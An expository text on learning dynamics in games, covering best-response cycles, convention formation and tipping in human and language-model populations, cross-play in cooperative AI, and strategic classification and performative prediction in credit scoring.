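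In the slow condition, play in the unstable games circled the equilibrium about ten times per period, and it reversed direction in the game with reversed payoffs, as the theory predicts. The stable game also produced cycles, although the theory predicts none in the long run. These cycles were significantly smaller than those in the unstable games and mostly shrank from one period to the next, but they levelled off about 0.1 from equilibrium. In the nine-second rounds, play still rotated in a consistent direction in the first unstable game but not in the stable game.

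The averages give little hint of all this movement.

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Equilibrium* | *25.0%* | *25.0%* | *50.0%* | *48.0* |
| *TASP, first unstable game* | *24.2%* | *31.0%* | *44.9%* | *51.1* |
| Stable game, slow | 23.6% | 26.5% | 50.0% | 48.0 |
| First unstable game, slow | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
| First unstable game, instant | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |

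Statistical tests rejected the equilibrium shares in every condition, but rejected the TASP in only two of the five conditions with an unstable game. The TASP is therefore the better prediction in unstable games, though not an exact one. The cycles were smaller than the Shapley triangle in all conditions. Cason and colleagues attribute this to imprecise best responses, which in theory produce smaller cycles.

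The Berlin students playing firms did not produce the predicted swings, perhaps because their setting was different. The rock-paper-scissors players could see their payoffs change continuously and moved in small steps at different times, which is close to what the equation assumes. Cason and colleagues leave open whether the coloured display was essential. Their results show that people can follow best-response cycles under favourable conditions, but not how often they do so under other conditions.

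### How common cycles are in random games

Shapley chose his game to make a point, so we can't infer from it how common such games are. In *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2018) drew the payoffs of two-player games at random and looked for cycles when the players take turns playing the best response to each other's last action. Cycles became more common as the number of actions grew and as the players' interests became more opposed. When each player had ten actions and the correlation between their payoffs was −0.7, only 2.7% of games had no cycle.

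They then simulated six other learning rules, including fictitious play and reinforcement learning, on 1,000 random games with 20 actions each. The number of actions in cycles, relative to the number of pure equilibria, explained more than 75% of the variation in how often each rule failed to converge. This ratio overestimated the failures of fictitious play because fictitious play can also converge to mixed equilibria.

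Some studies of random games find that play usually settles, because the players' payoffs in those games are positively correlated. In *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated Payoffs*, Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) find that play almost always settles in large two-player games if there is any fixed positive probability p that the players receive the same payoff from a given combination of actions. When payoffs are independent, a best response has only about a one-in-m chance of reaching an equilibrium, where m is the number of actions, and the players usually return to an earlier action first. When the players share a payoff, an action that is best for one is often best for the other too, so the chance of stopping is roughly p/2 per move, however large the game is.

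The number of players and the order of moves account for the rest.

| Study | Players | Actions each | Order of moves | Payoffs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangallo and colleagues | 2 | 10 | In turn | Opposed (−0.7) | 2.7% of games have no cycle |
| Heinrich and colleagues | 2 | m, large | In turn | Independent | Play settles with probability near √(π/m) |
| Heinrich and colleagues | 3 or more | Any, in large games | Fixed rotation | Independent | Play almost never settles |
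| Heinrich and colleagues | 3 or more | Any, in large games | Random | Independent | Play settles in almost every game with a pure equilibrium |
| Mimun and colleagues | 2 | Many | In turn | Sometimes shared | Play almost always settles |
| Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues | 2 | Many | Simultaneous | Potential game | Play usually alternates between two combinations |

For two players with 100 independent payoffs per row and column, the formula in the second row gives about 18%. A random order of moves does not help two players the way it helps three or more, because a player who moves twice in a row repeats the same best response.

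Karelas, Lugosi and Zhang (2026) count the cycles in *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games*, again for two players who take turns. They treat each pure equilibrium as a cycle of the shortest kind. With independent payoffs and n actions per player, the expected number of cycles grows like half the natural logarithm of n, so a game with 1,000 actions per player has fewer than four on average. The longest cycle typically involves on the order of √n actions. Symmetric games, in which the players have interchangeable roles, have about one and a half times as many cycles. If the players have identical payoffs, every cycle is a pure equilibrium.

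Large random zero-sum games almost never have a pure equilibrium. When each player has ten actions, only about one game in 9,000 has one, according to the formula in Karelas and colleagues. Players who respond to each other's last action will therefore cycle in nearly all of these games, yet Robinson's theorem guarantees that under fictitious play the averages converge in every one. Whether learning "converges" in zero-sum games thus depends on the learning rule and on whether the term refers to averages or to current play.

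### Which cycles last

A cycle that appears when players best-respond to the last action may not persist when they best-respond to the whole history of play. *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2026) gives a test for whether it does. The test tracks the total payoff each action would have earned so far. These totals grow at constant rates between switches of action, so a matrix converts the totals at one switch into those at the next. Multiplying the matrices for all the switches in one lap of the cycle gives a matrix for the whole lap. The cycle is stable if this matrix has one real eigenvalue larger than all the others in absolute value, and if starting from the totals in its eigenvector leads the players through the same sequence, with a positive amount of time at every step. That eigenvalue is then greater than one, and each lap takes that many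 times as long as the one before. For Shapley's game, it is the 9.9 found above.

The test also explains why Shapley's result can't occur when each player has only two actions. In a two-by-two game that cycles, the relevant totals return to their old values after each lap, so in continuous time the laps don't get longer and the averages converge to the equilibrium. With longer cycles, the averages can keep cycling forever. A cycle is stable if no player can ever gain by switching to a combination of actions outside it, as in Shapley's game. This sufficient condition can be checked without eigenvalues and depends only on which payoffs are larger, so small errors in estimating the payoffs do not affect the conclusion.

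Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that exactly the same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic, in which actions that earn more than average gradually gain share. This dynamic is the continuous-time form of multiplicative weights, a common learning algorithm, so the cycles are not limited to players who switch abruptly to a best response. The test can quickly check whether a proposed cycle is stable, but it does not provide a fast way to find the stable cycles of a large game, and it does not cover play that never repeats. (Cycles among trained game-playing agents are covered in the discussion of agents that train against a growing set of opponents.)

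## Populations that settle on a convention and change it

In rock-paper-scissors, an action's payoff falls as more of the population adopts it, so the best response keeps changing. The payoff from following a convention such as keeping left rises as more people follow it, so a population that best-responds in such a game settles on one convention. Several are possible, however, and an outside push can move the population from one to another.

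### The population equation

In 1991 Itzhak Gilboa and Akihiko Matsui proposed the rule dx/dt = b(x) − x, which the rock-paper-scissors population above followed. The population, x, moves towards the current best response, b(x), at a rate proportional to the distance between them.

Suppose people meet in random pairs and each uses one of two conventions. Two people who both use A get 2 each, two who both use B get 3 each, and a mismatch pays nothing. If a share p of the population uses B, then B earns 3p on average and A earns 2(1 − p). B is better once p exceeds 0.4, so

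dp/dt = 1 − p if p > 0.4

dp/dt = −p if p < 0.4

One unit of time is the average interval between one person's revisions. A population that starts with 41% on B reaches 78% after one unit and 92% after two. If it starts with 39%, it falls to 14% and then 5%. At exactly 40%, both conventions earn 1.2 and the population is in a mixed equilibrium, but the slightest disturbance sends it toward one convention or the other.

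### Programs that always play B

Now suppose everyone uses A, and somebody introduces programs that always use B. The table shows what the people do for different shares of programs in the combined population.

| Share of programs | A earns at first | B earns at first | People who end up on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.60 | 0.60 | None |
| 39% | 1.22 | 1.17 | None |
| 41% | 1.18 | 1.23 | All |

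If researchers raised the share of programs step by step to 39% and recorded how people reacted, they would see nobody switch. A model fitted to their data would predict that nobody switches at 41% either, when in fact everyone would switch.

A town of 1,000 people would need 667 programs to reach a 40% share. Fewer are enough if a fraction q of the people already use B when the programs arrive. The programs' share then only has to exceed (0.4 − q)/(1 − q), which is 25% for q = 20%.

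The programs don't have to stay for everyone to switch to B. With a 41% share of programs, the fraction of people on B after time t is 1 − e^(−t), which passes 40% at t = 0.51. If the programs disappear after that, the rest of the people still switch to B. A return to A would then take a committed share of more than 60%.

### A move to a worse convention

With the payoffs swapped, matching on A pays 3 and matching on B pays 2. Everyone again starts on A. B is now the best response only if 2p is greater than 3(1 − p), which means the share p playing B must be above 60%. If programs make up more than that share, everyone goes from earning 3 to earning 2. Each person still gains at the time of switching. With 61% programs, for example, A earns 1.17 at first and B earns 1.22. Removing the programs afterwards doesn't bring A back, because a person who returned to A alone would earn nothing.

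A minority can have the same effect if the worse convention is also the safer one. Suppose B gives a payoff of 2 whatever the other person does, while A still gives 3 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. B is then the best response once more than a third of the population uses it. Game theorists call B risk-dominant because it is the best response to someone who is equally likely to use either convention (B gives 2, and A gives 1.5 on average). So programs that make up 34% of a population can move it to a convention that is worse for everyone, which is one way that deploying an AI system could select an equilibrium.

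### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which the process ends at that equilibrium. In the first example, A's basin is every share of B below 40%, and B's basin is every share above 40%.

Which basin a starting point belongs to can depend on how people learn. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules*, compare best-response dynamics with the replicator dynamic described earlier. In symmetric games with two actions, the basins are identical under both. With three actions, Golman and Page construct games in which the two rules lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. In one of these games, the payoffs are:

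| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Action 1** | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| **Action 2** | −123 | 2 | 2 |
| **Action 3** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a third of the population uses each action. Under best-response dynamics, people move to action 3, because the other two lose on average. The shares of actions 1 and 2 shrink together. Once action 1 falls below 1.6%, action 2 earns a positive payoff, and everyone ends up using it. Under the replicator dynamic, action 2 disappears almost at once because it initially loses about 40 per meeting. Action 1 then does better than action 3, and everyone ends up using action 1.

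The payoffs and the starting point are the same in both cases, so a forecaster who knew them exactly could still predict the wrong equilibrium. Golman and Page note that such learning rules have been difficult to tell apart in laboratory experiments.

### Rare mistakes and long waits

A population that only best-responds stays in its basin of attraction unless something outside disturbs it. In 1993 H. Peyton Young and, separately, Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob studied what happens when people occasionally make mistakes. Enough mistakes at the same time can move the population into another basin, so no convention lasts forever. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if the population spends a substantial share of its time there as mistakes become extremely rare.

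Take the first example again, with B as the better convention. In every round, each person best-responds to the previous round, but 5% of the time uses the other convention by mistake. A group of 12 leaves A only if at least five people make a mistake in the same round, and leaves B only if at least eight do.

| Group size | Mistakes needed to leave A | Average wait | Mistakes needed to leave B | Average wait |
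|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 5,400 rounds | 8 | 62 million rounds |
| 24 | 10 | 10 million rounds | 15 | 39 trillion rounds |

Halving the rate of mistakes makes the wait in A about 28 times longer in the smaller group, and the wait in B about 230 times longer. The share of time spent on B therefore approaches 100% as mistakes become rarer, which makes B stochastically stable. In coordination games with two actions, the stochastically stable equilibrium is the risk-dominant one, even if it is the worse of the two. With three actions, the stochastically stable equilibrium can also depend on the learning rule, as Golman and Page point out.

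With one round a day, a population of 12 takes 15 years on average to leave A, and a population of 24 takes 27,000 years. Stochastic stability is therefore little use for forecasting what a large population will do, because the payoffs will have changed long before it leaves A.

Glenn Ellison showed in 1993 that the waits are much shorter if people respond only to their neighbours. Suppose the group stands in a ring and each person looks only at the two people beside them. Someone with one neighbour on A and one on B will choose B, because a 50% share is enough. So if two neighbours switch to B by mistake at the same moment, both will stay on B, and B will spread outwards from them however large the ring is.

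The long waits also depend on agents making mistakes independently. That assumption is reasonable for people but less so for copies of one program, since a single faulty update could make all 24 choose B in the same round.

### Naming games among language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether groups of language models form conventions and whether a minority can overturn them. The four models, all from 2023 or 2024, were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Meta's Llama. Each group consisted of copies of one model, usually 24.

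In every interaction, two randomly chosen agents each picked a name from a list of letters. If they picked the same letter, each gained 100 points, and if not, each lost 50. An agent's prompt contained its last five interactions, with both players' choices and the points. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a group. The researchers shuffled the list for each agent every time to rule out a preference for whichever letter came first.

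With each of the four models, the agents all settled on one letter. When they had ten letters to choose from, they settled on some far more often than others, and the most common choices differed between models. The researchers then reduced the list to Q and M to find out why.

| Model | First choice is M | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
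|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 50% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 51% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |

Agents with no history chose the two letters about equally often, but most groups settled on M as their convention. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. The evidence for this bias in Claude is weak, because a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

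The Llama 3.1 groups' bias toward M comes from how a single agent reacts to its history. An agent that played M against Q, then Q against M, goes back to M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it goes back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, the share of M has risen to 56%, and every further success with M reinforces that lead.

So the single model does have a bias, but a test of first choices cannot detect it. Such a test covers only an empty memory, which each agent encounters once. Every later situation includes a history of interaction with other agents, so the model has to be tested on those histories as well.

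### How small a minority is enough

In the second part of the experiment, a group started in complete agreement on one letter, and some "committed" agents then used the other letter every time. The last two columns of the table give the number of committed agents needed to convert the rest. In the Llama 3.1 groups, agreement on Q collapsed without any committed agents. Each figure comes from ten runs (three for Llama 3), and the Llama 3 agents had a shorter memory, so differences between models are approximate.

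Both letters pay the same, so an agent that best-responded to the whole group would switch only if more than half of it used the other letter. Yet five committed agents out of 24 were enough with Claude. A short memory alone could explain a threshold that low. Suppose agents best-respond to their last five partners, by choosing the letter that at least three of them used. If c is the share of committed agents and q the fraction of the others' choices that match the committed letter, an agent meets that letter with probability p = c + (1 − c)q. In a large population, q then settles where

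q = 10p³ − 15p⁴ + 6p⁵

which is the probability of meeting the letter at least three times in five. With c = 15%, q settles at about 6%. Above 16.5%, the only solution is q = 1, and everyone converts. The committed agents occasionally make up most of someone's last five partners by chance, and each agent who switches makes this more likely for the others.

The threshold also depends on the direction of the change, which memory length does not explain. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) measured this dependence in *Indirect tipping* for every pair among eight words, using four small open models and a mathematical approximation for large populations. For one pair with a DeepSeek model, committed agents could bring about the change in one direction when they made up 3% of the population, but the reverse took more than 63%. Some changes were impossible for a committed group of any size, and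 others happened without one. A convention that is hard to replace with one alternative may therefore be easy to replace with another, and a sequence of changes can sometimes succeed where a direct change fails. The thresholds closely matched the point at which adding committed agents stopped enlarging the new convention's basin of attraction.

Group size also affects which convention a population settles on. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible history, and used these probabilities to simulate groups of any size. Chance in the first few interactions often decided the outcome in small groups, but its effects averaged out in large ones, which always settled on the same word if they reached agreement. When Llama chose between "short"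 and "tall", the result was certain with only two agents, while for Qwen and a different pair of words, chance still affected the result with around 10,000. The word that single agents preferred sometimes lost. A test on a small group can therefore end with either word even when a large deployment could only settle on one.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports a related trend in opinion experiments with newer models, including GPT-5 mini. As groups grew from 20 to 500 agents, the pull of the majority stayed the same or grew slightly, while the built-in preference for one opinion tended to weaken.

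Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, dispute that conventions arise spontaneously in the naming game. They gave 14 models the rules, and most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful choice as the best move, so the groups may be reproducing what the models had read about such games. In their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery and colleagues report that every model they asked interpreted the game as having a single partner. If agents had kept repeating their first successful choice, different pairs would have settled on different letters and the group would never have agreed.

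The objection is a good reason not to treat these groups as a model of human society. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) also warns that language models behave inconsistently in social simulations. But familiarity with the game does not help a model predict whether Q or M will win, so the objection does little to weaken the findings on collective bias and thresholds.

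### Partners from separate training runs

Suppose one population has settled on A and another on B. Each does well by itself, with payoffs of 2 and 3, but a pair with one member from each gets nothing. Agents trained by self-play in a cooperative game can fail in the same way, because each training run is in effect a separate population. Testing an agent against copies of itself cannot reveal that its conventions are arbitrary, but cross-play can, because it pairs agents from separate training runs. If a task involves ten arbitrary choices between two equally good options, two independent runs have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of agreeing on all ten.

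Much of this research uses Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own. They give each other a limited number of hints and try to play the cards in order, scoring at most 25 points. Self-play agents develop private codes, in which a hint about a colour might mean "play your newest card". A partner from another training run may interpret the same hint differently.

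In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed Other-Play, a method to keep agents from learning arbitrary conventions that fail with new partners. In their example, two strangers each pull one of ten levers and get a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, so agents from two separate runs match only one time in nine. During training, Other-Play randomly relabels whatever is interchangeable, here the nine levers, so an agent can't rely on a particular one of them. It learns to pull the tenth, which any other agent trained this way will also choose. In the card game Hanabi, Other-Play relabels the colours.

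A later method, off-belief learning, prevents private codes more directly. An agent interprets its partner's past moves as if a fixed earlier policy had made them, so it gains nothing by hiding a message in a move. The first of these policies is completely random. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested agents trained this way with three kinds of partner: agents from other runs of the same method, an artificial player called rank bot, and clone bot, which imitates recorded human games. They also trained some agents on 3,200 games played by one of the two bots.

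| Training | Other runs | Rank bot | Clone bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 23.66 | 14.47 | 16.19 |
| With rank bot's games | 23.59 | 15.66 | 16.36 |
| With clone bot's games | 23.54 | 14.33 | 16.64 |

Cross-play between runs is almost perfect, but the agents lose seven to nine points with either bot. A high cross-play score shows only that agents from different runs of the same method work well together. Cui and colleagues measure distribution shift by the gap between self-play and cross-play. With off-belief learning the gap was 1.4% of the maximum score, so by that measure the method had nearly eliminated the shift. The extra games raised the score with the matching bot by 1.2 and 0.5 points, only slightly more than the uncertainty in the averages.

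### Overcooked

In 2019, Micah Carroll and colleagues turned the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and prepare as many dishes as they can, into a test of cooperation with people. Their self-play agents did much worse with human partners than with copies of themselves. Agents trained alongside a model fitted to recorded human play did better with people than the self-play agents did.

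Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, show that a self-play agent can fail just because its partner follows a different convention. In a small kitchen called cramped room, one agent scored 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a partner the researchers had trained to expose its weaknesses. The agent had learned a convention in which both cooks move around each other clockwise, though anticlockwise works equally well. This partner moved anticlockwise, so the two blocked each other's way.

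Training against such partners should make an agent more robust, but in a cooperative game an adversary can lower the score by refusing to cooperate. Suppose the game with conventions A and B had a third action that gave both players −1 whatever the other did. An adversary would always choose it, and the learner could not prevent this. Lauffer and colleagues therefore require the adversary's policy to be a best response to at least one possible partner. The third action is never a best response, so the adversary has to use A or B, and the learner has to prepare for both. In a single round, the learner's best protection is to play A with probability 0.6, which earns 1.2 on average against either convention. In a longer game, the learner can watch its partner and adapt.

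Rational policy gradient puts this rule into practice by giving each adversary a training partner, called a manipulator. The adversary learns only to do well with its manipulator. The algorithm adjusts the manipulator so that the habits the adversary learns from it cause problems for the learner. This creates its own distribution shift, because agents train with manipulators but later play with one another. To limit this shift, Lauffer and colleagues include a small proportion of games with the eventual partners in training.

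They also applied the rule to adversarial diversity, a method that looks for different conventions by training agents to do well with themselves and badly with one another. In the cramped room kitchen, these agents scored 240 in self-play and 1.25 in cross-play without the rule. The low cross-play score was misleading because the agents had learned to stand in front of the plates when they met an unfamiliar partner. With the rule, they scored 240 in both. In two more complex kitchens, their cross-play scores were well above those of ordinary self-play but not perfect.

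The gains vary with the game and the opponent. In a coin-collecting game where the agents could not see each other, the diversity-trained agent scored 0.98 in training but only 0.25 against one kind of adversary, while an agent trained by ordinary self-play scored 0.16 against it. An agent trained with another variant of rational policy gradient fell only from 0.93 to 0.84. The Hanabi tests used a simplified game with three or four colours, and the main experiments paired the agents with other trained agents, not with people.

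## A lender whose applicants respond to its score

Best-response dynamics can arise even when only one side uses machine learning. A lender that scores loan applicants gives them a reason to change whatever the score depends on, and the lender then refits the score to the applicants it now sees. Each side responds to the other's last move, as the firms do in Cournot's model.

### One applicant near the cutoff

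*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game with two moves. The lender publishes a rule for accepting and rejecting applicants. Each applicant then changes their features only if doing so costs less than they would gain from acceptance. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits first and the other responds. The lender aims to make the correct decision about each applicant as they were before any changes.

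Suppose a loan is worth $100 to every applicant and each extra point on the credit score costs $4, so nobody will pay for 25 points or more. In past data, applicants with at least 600 points were worth lending to, so the lender sets the cutoff there. An applicant with 580 points pays $80 for the missing 20 and gains $20 overall. An applicant with 570 points would have to pay $120, so they don't raise their score. The lender therefore accepts everyone who started above 575.

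A lender that anticipates this can move the cutoff to 625. Applicants who started above 600 find it worth paying to reach the new cutoff, and those who started lower do not. The decisions are right again, but a good applicant who started at 605 now has to spend $80 to get a loan that used to require no effort.

The higher cutoff works only because raising a score is equally hard for everyone. If half the applicants cannot raise their scores at all, no single cutoff is right for both halves, because 625 shuts out good applicants who can't raise their scores and 600 admits bad applicants who can. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) similarly note that manipulating a linear score does not reduce its accuracy if everyone is equally good at it, because everyone's behaviour shifts by the same amount. Manipulation can even improve accuracy if the people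 who find it easy are also the ones the lender wants.

Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to find a nearly optimal rule when the cost of a change depends only on a price for each state, as it does here. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, which makes an efficient method very unlikely. They tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, with an assumed cost for each change a spammer might make. Their method beat a standard classifier even with little gaming and a cost function that was only roughly right.

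### Gaming and real improvement

Children whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. Hardt and colleagues point out that if a school used this fact for admissions, parents could buy an attic full of unread books. Their children would look like better candidates without being better prepared. This is gaming rather than real improvement, which a child could achieve by studying harder.

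Whether a credit model stays accurate depends on whether applicants who raise their scores also lower their risk of default. Suppose that in the training data, 12% of borrowers with a score of 580 default, and 10% of those with 600. If an applicant with 580 gains 20 points through a trick, the model predicts a 10% risk, but the applicant's risk is still 12%. If the applicant gains the points by paying off a debt that made default more likely, the risk may fall to 10%, in which case the prediction is correct.

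In both cases, the lender sees more scores of 600 than before. The relation between score and default changes only in the gaming case, and the lender doesn't learn of the change until the loans come due. Most work on strategic classification assumes pure gaming. Real applicants may combine gaming with real improvement, for instance by paying off a debt just before they apply and running it up again afterwards.

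### Retraining as a best response

A lender rarely knows how hard each change is for its applicants, so it usually waits for new repayment data and refits the model. Retraining is a short-sighted best response, because it picks the model that would have done best against the latest applicants.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the standard framework. Let θ be the model's parameters and ℓ(z; θ) its loss on a data point z. The distribution map D(θ) gives, as before, the distribution that arises in response to the model. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that it produces itself:

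PR(θ) = E_{z ~ D(θ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

Here θ appears twice, because it determines both the predictions and the data. Repeated retraining holds the data fixed at what the last model produced and changes only the predictions:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E_{z ~ D(θₜ)} [ ℓ(z; θ) ]

Gaming is one source of the map D, but the framework also covers effects that nobody intends. For example, a bank that thinks an applicant is risky charges more interest, and the higher interest makes default more likely. The survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) notes that the framework makes assumptions about how smoothly the data respond to the model, instead of about what the applicants want. (Several lenders can also share one population of applicants, a case that belongs with the predictors that retrain together.)

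### A prediction that moves its own target

In the simplest case, the lender predicts only the average loss per loan and charges more when it predicts a higher loss. Suppose higher prices cause more borrowers to default, so that the average loss is $10 plus half the lender's current prediction.

Before the lender uses any prediction, the average loss is 10, so the first model predicts 10. Once that model is in use, the average rises to 15. The lender refits the model to predict 15, and the average rises to 17.5. With further refits, the predictions approach 20, twice the average in the original data. A prediction of 20 is correct once the model is in use, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. A model that predicts 20 is performatively stable, meaning that it is optimal for the data its own use produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged.

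The table shows what happens if the effect of the prediction is different from one half.

| Effect per dollar predicted | 1st model | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Stable prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 15 | 17.50 | 18.75 | 19.38 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 21 | 33.10 | 46.41 | 61.05 | −100 |
| −1.1 | 10 | −1 | 11.10 | −2.21 | 12.43 | 4.76 |

With an effect of 1.1, each model's error is 10% larger than the last one's. The first predicts 10 when the result is 21, and the second predicts 21 when the result is 33.10. The stable prediction is −100, and retraining moves away from it. In the third row, a high prediction reduces losses, perhaps because the lender becomes more careful. The predictions then overshoot by more each time, like the output of the four Cournot firms.

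### Stable and optimal models

A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. In the example with one half, the stable model is also optimal under squared error if the prediction changes the average loss but not the spread around it. The stable and optimal models can differ when predictions affect how predictable the outcomes are.

Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same numbers can describe borrowers. Suppose borrowers fall into two groups of equal size. Without a model, 70% of the risky group and 30% of the safe group default. The model predicts a default probability of 0.5 + θ for the risky group and 0.5 − θ for the safe one. The lender bases interest rates on these predictions, which raises the risky group's default rate by 0.2 × θ and lowers the safe group's by the same amount.

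| Model | θ | Predicted default, risky group | Actual default, risky group | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original data | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model has the lowest error even though it exaggerates the difference in risk between the groups. The exaggeration drives their default rates further apart, and outcomes are easier to predict when the rates are closer to 0% or 100%. A lender that retrained the optimal model would lose this advantage, because the next fit would have θ = 0.27 and later ones would return to 0.25. "Optimal" refers only to the lender's prediction error. Under the optimal model, more of the risky group and fewer of the safe group default than under the stable one.

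A stable model corresponds to a Nash equilibrium. An optimal model, such as the cutoff of 625, corresponds to the lender's best opening move in a Stackelberg game. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close if the model affects the data only weakly and the loss function is well behaved.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

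ε < γ / β

where ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, γ the strong convexity of the loss and β its smoothness. To see why, suppose the lender changes its parameters by a distance d.

Given the sensitivity ε, the data move by at most ε × d in response. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average distance that data points must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Because the loss is smooth, this movement changes its slope by at most β × ε × d. The loss is also strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in every direction and so has a single lowest point. The change in slope moves that point by at most β × ε × d / γ.

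So a change of d in one model leads to a change of at most (εβ/γ) × d in the next. If this factor is below one, the changes shrink towards zero. In the single-number example with squared error, β equals γ, so the factor is the size of the effect, 0.5 or 1.1.

None of the assumptions can be dropped in general. Suppose the loss is the outcome times θ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome is a small fraction of the θ in use. This loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range, and retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however small the fraction is. There may also be no stable model. If the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half and 1 whenever it predicts less, retraining produces 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, because the outcome always goes against the prediction, as it would with an opponent who profits from every wrong guess.

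One way to satisfy the condition is to add a penalty for large parameters, which increases γ. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, warn that this can remove the equilibria that matter. In the example with an effect of 1.1, a penalty strong enough to halve every fitted prediction makes retraining converge to a prediction of 11.11. The actual average loss is 22.22, twice the prediction, and retraining never corrects the error.

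### Retraining in simulations

Perdomo and colleagues tested repeated retraining on real credit records with simulated gaming. The data covered 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted, and included ten features for each person. Applicants could change three of these: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each applicant shifted each of the three by ε times its weight in the lender's logistic regression, in whichever direction lowered the predicted risk. Their default outcomes stayed the same.

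Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and failed to converge for large ones. The theorem guarantees convergence only when ε is below a threshold of at most 0.027. Only one tested value, 0.01, was that low, so retraining also converged at values the theorem doesn't cover. A second procedure, which takes one small step towards the new fit each round, also converged for small ε, although no tested value met the stricter condition that guarantees this. A lender that fails these conditions may therefore still be able to retrain safely. But a lender can't use the simulation to find its own ε, because the applicants' response in it was assumed.

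The amount of past data the lender uses also matters. In a simulation by Björkegren and colleagues, a policymaker pays people according to three features. The most informative feature is also the easiest to change, and some people are ten times as good at changing features as others. Each round, the policymaker refits the payment rule to all the data so far.

| Rule | Weight on the easiest feature | Squared error if nobody responds | Squared error once people respond |
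|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the original data | 3.04 | 0.27 | 3,961 |
| 1st refit | 0.06 | 3.28 | 626 |
| 2nd refit | 0.17 | 12.86 | 8.37 |
| 100th refit | 0.32 | 8.44 | 2.11 |
| 1,000th refit | 0.49 | 9.21 | 1.96 |
| Fitted to anticipate responses | 0.50 | 9.16 | 1.94 |

Refitting to all past data resembles fictitious play, and in this example it slowly approaches the best rule. When the policymaker uses only the previous round's data, the rule alternates indefinitely between high and low weights on the feature that is easiest to manipulate. Björkegren and colleagues chose this example to show how badly retraining can go, so it isn't evidence of how often that happens.

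The last rule in the table comes from a different method, which estimates how hard each change is for applicants and accounts for their best responses when fitting the rule. It finds a good rule in one step, but the result depends on those estimates. When the estimates were twice the true values and left out the links between features, the error was 10.83, higher than after two ordinary refits.

### Hard problems just above the threshold

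When εβ/γ is one or more, plain retraining can fail, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that other methods are unlikely to find a stable model efficiently in general. When the ratio is just above one, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard. This means it is at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, for which no efficient method is known. The result holds even with squared error and data that respond linearly to the model.

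An efficient method still works when the ratio is slightly above one, but this margin shrinks with the fourth power of the accuracy required. If the lender wants an accuracy of 0.001 on their measure, hard cases already exist at a ratio of about 1.07. Retraining slows down before it fails. In the single-number example, an effect of 0.99 means the error takes 69 refits to halve.

The stable prediction of −100 above takes one line of algebra. With many parameters and a linear response, a stable model is still the solution of a set of linear equations, as long as the parameters can take any value. In the hard cases, the parameters have limits. Some parameters of the stable model may then be at their limits while others are not, and the number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

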